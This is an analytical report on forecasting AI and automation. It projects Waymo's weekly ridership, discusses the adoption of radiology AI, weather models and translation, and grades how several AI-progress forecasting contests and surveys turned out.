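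Cars also cost money before they earn any. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion more in the autumn, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). The division of Alphabet that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's share of either figure, so outsiders can't tell how close a single taxi is to paying for itself.

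Finally, a driverless taxi service still needs people to do some of a taxi driver's work. Waymo pays a gig worker around $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open, and it has separate staff to answer passengers' calls and to advise cars that are stuck. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business makes money. He wrote in January that cars were believed to need help every few miles, but the first hard numbers suggest they need it less often. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses reports to the state's regulator, which show 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. The reports may leave out requests that a car made without stopping.

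### Waymo's target of a million rides a week

Waymo's *2025 year in review* (December 2025) said the company was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana repeated the target in February 2026, specifying paid rides in the United States.

The long-run trend supported her. Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in late March 2026. That tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) in 22 months, or one doubling every seven months or slightly less. At that pace, Waymo would have reached a million in October, with more than two months to spare.

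The trend in Waymo's ridership looks different when it is split into shorter periods. The Star's *Waymo's robotaxis now beyond 250,000 driverless rides every week* (2025) gives the weekly counts for early 2025, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* gives the count for March 2026.

| Period | Paid rides a week | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to February 2025 | 50,000 to 200,000 | 5 months |
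| April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 11 months |
| Whole period | 50,000 to 500,000 | 7 months |

To reach the target, Waymo needed to double in the nine months from March, a slower pace than its average but faster than its most recent doubling. A forecaster who used only the latest doubling would have projected about 890,000 for the end of December and given Waymo somewhat less than even odds of reaching the target.

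Annual totals hid the slowdown in Waymo's growth because they compare one year's average with the previous year's, so they still include the very fast growth of late 2024. Waymo provided about 15 million rides in 2025, three times its 2024 total, which would imply a doubling every seven or eight months if growth were steady.

Waymo's public figure has barely changed since March. TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* still put it at more than 500,000 in late October, with the target still in place, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gave the same number in early December. "More than 500,000" is only a lower bound, so a forecaster has to estimate the real figure from other evidence.

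California's regulator publishes exact ride counts. Hubbard reports a record 1.53 million Waymo rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces estimates of Waymo's fleet by city, which put roughly 2,150 of at least 3,800 cars in California. That is about 166 rides a week for each Californian car. If cars in other states were as busy, Waymo sold about 630,000 rides a week in September. They were probably less busy, since Waymo had only just started in many of those cities, so the true figure was between 500,000 and 630,000.

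Herger estimates 4 million rides a month, or over 900,000 a week, which would nearly meet the target. But the estimate assumes 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco area alone, which can't be right because all of California averaged fewer than 1.3 million a month in July and August.

At 166 rides per car per week, Waymo would need about 6,000 cars to provide a million rides a week. It had roughly 4,000 in October, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which also cites a report from unnamed sources that the company wanted 8,000 by the end of the year. More cars might not have brought proportionally more rides. In the third quarter, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand.

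California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, a year after the company began carrying passengers on them. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on 11 November and made it public six days later. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well, but it still carries passengers on ordinary streets. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according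 to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The earlier pause gives a rough idea of the effect on ridership. Weekly rides in California fell 13 per cent, from a peak of 330,400 in April to an average of 288,000 in July and August, although some of the drop may have been seasonal. Rides recovered in September, after the freeways had reopened.

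As of early December, Waymo has until 31 December to meet the target. It will almost certainly miss, and even a 1 per cent chance of success seems generous. How a forecasting question about the target resolves depends on its wording. Waymo has no duty to publish a weekly count, and the regulator's figures cover only one state. A question that requires an announcement will resolve no if Waymo stops mentioning the number.

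### Projecting rides to the end of 2027

For a longer forecast, the forecaster can compare Waymo's growth with that of other complicated machines. Brooks uses the Falcon 9 rocket, whose growth he admits he failed to foresee. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, growth of 38 per cent a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. This is growth in total launches to date, so it is only a loose guide to growth in weekly rides. Electric cars are a less encouraging comparison. Their share of US car sales rose to a record 10.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 as buyers hurried to use an expiring tax credit, and Brooks expected it to fall afterwards.

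The table projects Waymo's paid rides in the last week of 2027. The rows for California and Falcon 9 start from the estimate of 630,000 for September 2026.

| Basis | Assumption | Rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's growth since May 2024 | Doubles every 7 months from March 2026 | 4.1 million |
| Waymo's fleet plan | 20,000 cars, 166 rides each | 3.3 million |
| Waymo's latest doubling | Doubles every 11 months from March 2026 | 1.9 million |
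| California over the past year | Grows 50 per cent a year | 1.1 million |
| Falcon 9 | Grows 38 per cent a year | 1.0 million |

The highest projection is already too high. It implies about 870,000 rides a week in September 2026, far more than Waymo can have sold. The fleet plan is a company's intention, reported through unnamed sources, and it assumes that demand keeps up. But California is Waymo's most developed market, so newer cities should grow faster than 50 per cent a year. A median of about 1.4 million with an 80 per cent interval from 0.7 to 2.8 million seems reasonable. The interval is wide because one serious crash could stop the service, as happened to Cruise, while a quick end to the freeway ban and a few thousand new cars could double the number of rides.

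### Radiologists after Hinton's prediction

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. His advice to stop training radiologists has held up much worse than his forecast of AI's capability.

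*AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and that average pay had reached $520,000, about 48 per cent more than in 2015. By then US regulators had cleared over 700 AI products for radiology. Most do one thing, such as flagging a possible stroke so that a doctor looks at that scan first. Their accuracy can fall sharply at hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. Some malpractice insurers also refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

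The strongest evidence for the technology comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång et al., 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 80,000 women to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score, and two radiologists read the riskiest while one read the rest. The software cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, and the doctors found at least as many cancers, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

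Radiologists also spend only a minority of their time reading scans, 36 per cent in a study of three hospitals that Mousa cites. The rest goes to tasks like talking to other doctors and supervising scans. If AI halved the reading time, each radiologist would save 18 per cent of her hours and could handle 22 per cent more patients (1/0.82). Employment would fall only if demand for scans grew by less than that, and demand has been growing as populations age and doctors order more imaging.

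In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He still thought he had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing. A forecaster in 2016 could have avoided most of the error by asking separately how well AI would read scans, who would be allowed to rely on it, and what other work radiologists do.

### Weather forecasts and translations

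Weather forecasting adopted AI much faster. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. In tests, GraphCast was more accurate on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures than the leading conventional model, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs on a supercomputer to simulate the physics of the atmosphere. The centre put its own AI system into daily service in February 2025, little more than a year after the paper was published, and now runs it beside the physical model.

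AI weather forecasting was adopted so quickly mainly because forecasts are easy to check. Each one can be compared with the actual weather within days. A centre that issues two forecasts a day gets 730 tests a year, each against observations from all over the world, and it can test a new system on decades of past weather before anyone depends on it. Waymo, by contrast, needs 275 million miles of driving to settle one question about deaths. A weather centre also doesn't need to buy a fleet or get permission to run a second model, and its users expect some forecasts to be wrong.

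The AI weather systems replaced less human work than one would expect from their scores. They learned from records compiled partly with physical models, and their forecasts start from a physical model's estimate of current atmospheric conditions. Meteorologists still decide when to issue a warning.

Machine translation took over forty years to reach half of Europe's professional translation businesses, but its use there rose quickly after 2023. Clients needed no permit to use it, and many could put up with a few clumsy sentences in an email.

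Demand for human work fell fastest where clients buy small jobs one at a time. Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, found that after ChatGPT appeared, postings on an online freelance marketplace for skills it could replace, including writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 per cent below their expected trend. The losses were steepest in jobs of one to three weeks. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that postings for graphic design and 3D modelling also fell, by 17 per cent relative to manual work, after image generators came out.

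Judging by how badly much later systems did on the Remote Labor Index, those image generators could not have matched professional designers on most jobs. Some clients evidently wanted cheaper work even if it was worse. A forecaster who waits for AI to match professionals before predicting a fall in demand will therefore predict it too late, at least for small, low-stakes jobs. Salaried employment changes much more slowly, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects slight growth in jobs for interpreters and translators.

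### How fast AI spreads through the economy

Measures of AI use across the economy differ so much that a forecast is meaningless unless it specifies the exact survey question. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks about their use of AI. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024. In late 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the reported share jumped from around 10 to around 17 per cent. Most of that increase came from the new question, so a trend line drawn through the change would greatly overstate the growth in adoption.

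Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed people instead of firms for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. By August 2024, about 39 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached only about 20 per cent two years after it opened to the mass market. Their later surveys estimated that generative AI assisted 4.1 per cent of all work hours in November 2024 and 5.7 per cent in August 2025.

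These numbers are compatible. If 38 per cent of workers use AI for 15 per cent of their hours, they use it for 5.7 per cent of all hours worked. A firm with a hundred staff counts as a user if one of them uses AI, and a firm whose staff use it without telling management may report that it doesn't use AI.

Brooks thinks most people expect technology to spread much faster than it does. In his experience, software takes twenty years or more to reach large scale even though copies cost nothing, because many businesses wait to see how it works for others or don't want to change how they operate. He thinks reshaping an economy takes over fifty years. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people always believe their own time is different.

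Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) develop this argument further in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the adoption of those products, and argue that people and institutions limit adoption. For example, factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors. They expect regulation and the need for evidence to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Waymo's freeway driving and insurers' treatment of AI diagnoses are both consistent with this.

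Most evidence of rapid adoption comes from products that people can use without an institution's approval. Google says its Gemini app has reached a billion users and is the fastest-growing product in its history (Associated Press, *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026). Google could offer the app to people who already had a phone and a Google account, whereas early internet users had to buy a computer. Some firms have also moved quickly, such as the software company described earlier, whose developers doubled their output of accepted changes in a little over a year.

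Both sides can cite real numbers because they measure different things. A person who asks Gemini one question a month counts as a user, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much work has changed. Hours of assisted work are closer to what an employer or a translator cares about, but they leave out work that an agent does alone. Brooks's examples also have a weakness, because he chose slow technologies after the fact. His fifty-year estimate would have been hard to defend for smartphones.

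The share of work hours assisted by AI grew by 39 per cent in the nine months to August 2025, a rate that doubles it about every 19 months. That is fast for a workplace technology but much slower than the improvement in the models. A forecast that applied METR's 89-day doubling time to this share would have put it at about 34 per cent by August 2025, six times the measured figure.

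## How numerical forecasts turned out

Several organisers have collected forecasts of test scores, revenue and other quantities, and later published the errors. Most groups have underestimated test scores since 2021, and a forecaster can correct for errors that are mostly in one direction. Forecasts of revenue, AI use at work, research activity and public concern have been wrong in both directions, and some of those errors come from the figures that organisers showed to respondents.

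### Steinhardt's contests, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score that any system would have on each of four tests on 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams up to professional level. The other two test how well systems recognise actions in videos (Something Something v2) and classify pictures altered to fool them (adversarial CIFAR-10).

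| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. The MATH record came from Minerva, a model whose score became public on the day the question closed. If the score had come out a day later, the record would still have been about 7 per cent and the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. But the forecasters had predicted only 52 per cent for June 2025, and Minerva almost reached that level three years early.

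Steinhardt doubts that carelessness or constraints on the forecasters explain the miss on MATH, although prizes averaged about $20 per person per question and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. He had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and no such interface, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's score, four years early, was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

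In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results fell well inside his ranges. MATH reached 69.6 per cent, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and MMLU reached 86.4 per cent, the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5 per cent in July 2022, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models' methods would give about 74 per cent.

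He made his own forecasts by listing the ways a score could rise and guessing how much each would add. He later attributed about half of the gain on MATH to GPT-4 being larger and better trained for its size, and most of the rest to training it to write out its steps. He had foreseen most of these sources but had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data.

One participant said he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Outsiders predicting the next record are therefore partly predicting when a company will announce a result it already has, so their forecasts could be too slow even if they understand the technology.

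### An average that hid two opposite errors

The Metaculus tournament that began in 2019 covered more kinds of questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress that would resolve between six months and more than six years later. Sixty-nine had resolved clearly by June 2023, when Prieto tested the crowd's final forecasts for bias (*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, 2023).

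For each question, Prieto calculated where the true value fell as a percentile of the crowd's forecast, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. If a crowd's forecasts of progress are neither too fast nor too slow, and its ranges are the right width, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Across all 69 questions, the departure from an even spread was not statistically significant.

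But forecasts can look unbiased overall even when they are biased in each category. Suppose 30 test scores fell evenly between the 50th and 100th percentiles of the crowd's forecasts, and 30 counts of research papers fell evenly between the 0th and 50th. Together they would cover the whole range evenly, although the crowd underestimated every score and overestimated every paper count. Prieto found a milder version of this pattern, in which the crowd underestimated scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. The crowd may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value, but that error was small enough to be chance.

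Prieto is cautious about concluding that AI improves quickly on tests while the rest of the world responds slowly, since some of the other questions had little to do with AI progress. For example, one group concerned the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. Paper counts over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after them.

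The forecasts were not very accurate either. About 70 per cent of them did better than spreading probability evenly over the possible range, but their average log score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus (higher is better). Forecasts looking about two years ahead did no worse than those looking less than a year ahead. When the crowd overestimated progress, it usually did so by a lot. More results fell below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th, although a well-calibrated crowd would have four times as many in the second range as in the first.

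### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict 172 outcomes in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and to try to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

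| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters' early forecasts of the 2024 MATH score had a 95th percentile of only 55 per cent, even though Minerva reached 50.3 per cent at about the time they were answering. He suspects the experts did better partly because they heard about Minerva in time.

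Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either group forecast. Climate experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so the AI experts were more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts were less accurate. Over all the short-run questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

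Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Many of the questions suited these rules because, unlike questions about AI test scores, they concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

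### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey, by Binksmith and colleagues, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress. Some also gave 80 per cent intervals. The table combines the survey's main numerical questions with Epoch AI's scoring.

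| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts' solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
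| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Epoch AI probably calculated the intervals for OSWorld when the result was still 66.3 per cent. Across all seven questions, about 77 per cent of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80 per cent. But this covers seven events, not 900 separate tests, and the respondents were clearly overconfident on revenue.

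The two most accurate medians were partly due to luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, with a reported FrontierMath score of about 24 per cent, up from the previous record of 2 per cent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a mid-2025 check, reports that people who answered after the announcement generally gave higher forecasts. The FrontierMath median was far too low before the announcement and somewhat too high after it, so the combined median almost exactly matched the result. On RE-Bench, Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have beaten the Gemini 3 Pro score used to resolve the question. Some respondents also predicted scores above about 1.8, the highest average the problems seem to allow.

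A few dozen respondents explained their answers. On Cybench, many thought that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. Others said the test was hard but didn't extrapolate from past scores. On OSWorld, the cautious forecasters thought that models would struggle to read a screen, but a program can do much of the test without looking at one. On SWE-bench Verified, people expected reasoning models to do well, companies to train specifically for the test, and scores to keep rising steeply until they neared the maximum. Epoch AI finds these arguments broadly right and can't say why the record stopped at 81 per cent.

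The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk rating in particular areas. The median was 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 for autonomy and 30 for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved yes, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time.

### How much of the revenue error came from the baseline?

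The revenue question shows how much a starting figure can matter. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By that December, the two biggest companies had about $6.4 billion between them. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure, while revenue grew to about 4.8 times its true December level.

If the respondents had seen $6.4 billion and applied the same multiple, they would have predicted $21.8 billion, and the result would have been 1.4 times their forecast instead of 1.9 times. Since 1.9 is roughly 1.4 × 1.4, the stale baseline and the underestimated growth contributed about equally to the error. Epoch AI attributes the error mostly to underestimated growth, because it reads many of the written explanations as assuming growth of two or three times a year. Some people might have confused annualised revenue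 (the latest month times twelve) with the year's total, but of the 33 who explained their forecast, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two meant the year's total, and the rest were vague.

By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern about AI. Some who forecast above 5 per cent expected job losses and worries about AI safety to become major public issues during 2025.

### LEAP's first results

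The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025, so few of its questions have resolved, but several due at the end of 2026 are nearly settled because the results have already passed the forecasts. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared its forecasts and his own with the results, and the Forecasting Research Institute has published other comparisons.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
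|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was higher than most of the panel) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| Longest task at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
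| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

The later FrontierMath score of 94 per cent isn't strictly a score on the problems that forecasters had in mind, because Epoch AI revised the test in 2026, and it now has 338 problems. The 40 per cent at the end of 2025 came before the revision and was already above Todd's forecast for a year later.

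Sources disagree about scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 hard problems from the third quarter of 2025, or 33 per cent. Todd gives 53 per cent by the end of 2025 without naming a problem set. Eight out of 15 would be 53 per cent, so his figure may come from another small set or another attempt, but it could also cover easier problems.

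With 15 problems, each is worth almost seven percentage points, and GPT-5.2's five successes are compatible with a true rate from 15 to 58 per cent. One reader commented that, when the panel answered, the four best models had solved one problem each and three between them. GPT-5.2's result is therefore a smaller advance for the field than a comparison with the previous record of one suggests. Still, GPT-5.2 reached the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 almost immediately after the survey closed on 20 December 2025.

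The panel seems to have underestimated AI-assisted work for a different reason, which was that its baseline was out of date. Its forecast of 4 per cent was double the outdated 2 per cent it had seen. Doubling the revised figure of 4.1 per cent would have given a forecast of about 8 per cent, which was too high, so the panel seems to have expected at least as much growth as occurred.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline also reveals underestimates sooner than overestimates. A forecast that a score will be 14 per cent by December can prove too low in January, but a forecast of 90 per cent can't be shown to be too high until December. Todd predicted $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 and now thinks this may be too high, but that can't be confirmed until the year is over. He also notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP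 or employment by now, and that none have appeared.

### Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, published her forecasts for 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence on 14 January. Her 2025 forecasts had been too high for almost every test, though her revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low. Her median forecast for METR's 50 per cent time horizon by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

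She started from Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was then measured at 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so two more doublings would give about 19 hours. She raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend. Later that month, METR estimated the recent doubling time at 89 days. At that pace, the horizon would reach a little over 100 hours by the end of 2026, about thirteen months after Opus 4.5's release.

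Cotra withdrew the forecast within weeks, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, half the growth she had expected for the year had happened by February. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could not show on its own that she was wrong. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, relied more on the model's results on long tasks. At least some of the time, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and it had solved four of them reliably. She found it implausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

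She also gave a reason why horizons might grow faster than any exponential. A one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months can usually be split into smaller pieces. An agent that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects if other agents divided up the work and kept records. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since people on a project benefit from an overall picture that no written plan captures.

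Measurement may never settle whether her original forecast was too slow. She forecast that the longest horizon METR would report would be 24 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. If it reports nothing higher than May's "at least 16 hours", her forecast will look too high, although she now thinks it was far too low. Her revenue forecast is easier to judge. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $110 billion of combined annualised revenue in December 2026, and by Todd's figures OpenAI and Anthropic alone had $100 billion in July.

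### Why forecasts are too slow

Todd blames his early misses partly on how he chose between trends. AI progress had sped up by early 2025, and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new one. Cotra made almost the same compromise for 2026. The compromise was reasonable because both trends were plausible at the time. The range was more of a mistake than the median. Cotra's 80th percentile of about 40 hours was less than half of what the fast trend implied, so she gave that trend much less than a 20 per cent chance of continuing all year.

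Todd's other explanation is that he thought about percentages on a linear scale, on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent looks trivial. The panel's answers on LiveCodeBench Pro suggest that others did the same. If they started from the leading models' score of 6.7 per cent (one problem in 15), the median expert expected a gain of about seven points in the first year and about five a year after that. On the logit scale, which suits test scores better, the gain is 0.82 in the first year and only 0.28 a year afterwards. At a steady 0.82 a year, the forecast for the end of 2030 would have been 81 per cent instead of 33. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, but it seems more likely that they drew a nearly straight line in percentage points.

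Outdated baselines account for about half of the AI Digest survey's error on revenue and probably all of the panel's error on AI-assisted work. On Cybench, an official test had already measured a score ten points above the one respondents saw. This cause of error is the easiest to fix, because someone only has to check the latest figure on the day of the forecast.

### Why forecasts are too fast

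The clearest cause of forecasting errors is overreaction to a single jump. In early 2025, 15 forecasters answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Their median was 65.7 per cent, with an interquartile range of 52 to 78.5, and the result was well below that range at 40.7. The o3 announcement had just raised the record, but part of that jump came from a difference in measurement, because Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, scored o3 lower than OpenAI had. The crowd later corrected its overestimate, and the last estimate on the page, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4 per cent.

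An Epoch AI analyst made a similar mistake in May 2025, expecting a score clearly above 50 per cent. About three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, so he thought even 75 per cent was reasonable. But those labels described how hard the problems are for people, and they did not reliably predict which ones AI would solve.

People can also be right about a technology and wrong about how the world will respond to it. That seems to explain the errors in forecasts of public concern, and perhaps in those of hydrogen prices, where experts knew what was technically possible but production stayed expensive. Revenue is an exception, since even people with very short timelines predicted barely half of what AI companies were earning by the end of 2025.

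Forecasts that expected test scores to rise too fast have been off by much less time than those that expected them to rise too slowly. The AI Digest respondents expected 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by December 2025, and a model had scored 95 per cent by June 2026, so their forecast was at most about six months early (ignoring the leaked problems that inflate later scores). Todd expected 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, but the record was already 94 per cent in September 2026, more than three years sooner.

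Five sets of forecasts covered test scores: the Metaculus tournament, Steinhardt's first contest, the 2022 tournament, the AI Digest survey and LEAP. All five tended to underestimate progress, though the AI Digest survey did so only slightly. If each set had been equally likely to lean either way, all five would lean the same way about one time in 16. This is suggestive but not conclusive, especially because the sets aren't independent, as MATH and MMLU appear in more than one of them.

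### Is one group reliably better?

In 2023, Steinhardt compared several sets of forecasts and ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. This ranking is weak evidence because it covers only two tests and he had to judge the tournament's forecasts for 2024 before that year began.

The 2022 tournament's results favour the experts over the superforecasters on AI. The experts gave 2.3 times as much probability to the MATH result, 3.5 times as much to MMLU, 2.2 times to QuALITY and 3.7 times to the Olympiad. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four came from better language models, and if they amount to one event, the odds are only about 3 to 1. The climate experts, however, were further off than the superforecasters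 on hydrogen and carbon capture.

Later comparisons show no consistent ranking of forecaster groups. On LEAP's question about 80 per cent reliability, superforecasters and experts gave almost the same median, but the superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 scored slightly worse on the five tests than people who expected it later. The difference was well within chance (p = 0.39), so long-term expectations were evidently a poor guide to forecasting skill over one year.

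*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an extremely rapid take-off of the kind people often dismiss as hype. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* finds that the scenario was too high on SWE-bench Verified and on company valuations, but slightly too low on OpenAI's revenue, which it put at $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. METR's 80 per cent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the project's original graph, which contained an error. According to Todd, events overall have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. He also rates the forecasts of AI company heads well if their "six months" is read as six to 18 months. However, the project graded its own predictions, and both it and Todd are judging a period in which optimists were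 bound to look good.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because the predictions had no probabilities attached, nobody can tell whether a 48 per cent hit rate is good. It would be excellent if the predictions seemed unlikely when the report made them, but poor if everybody expected them to come true.

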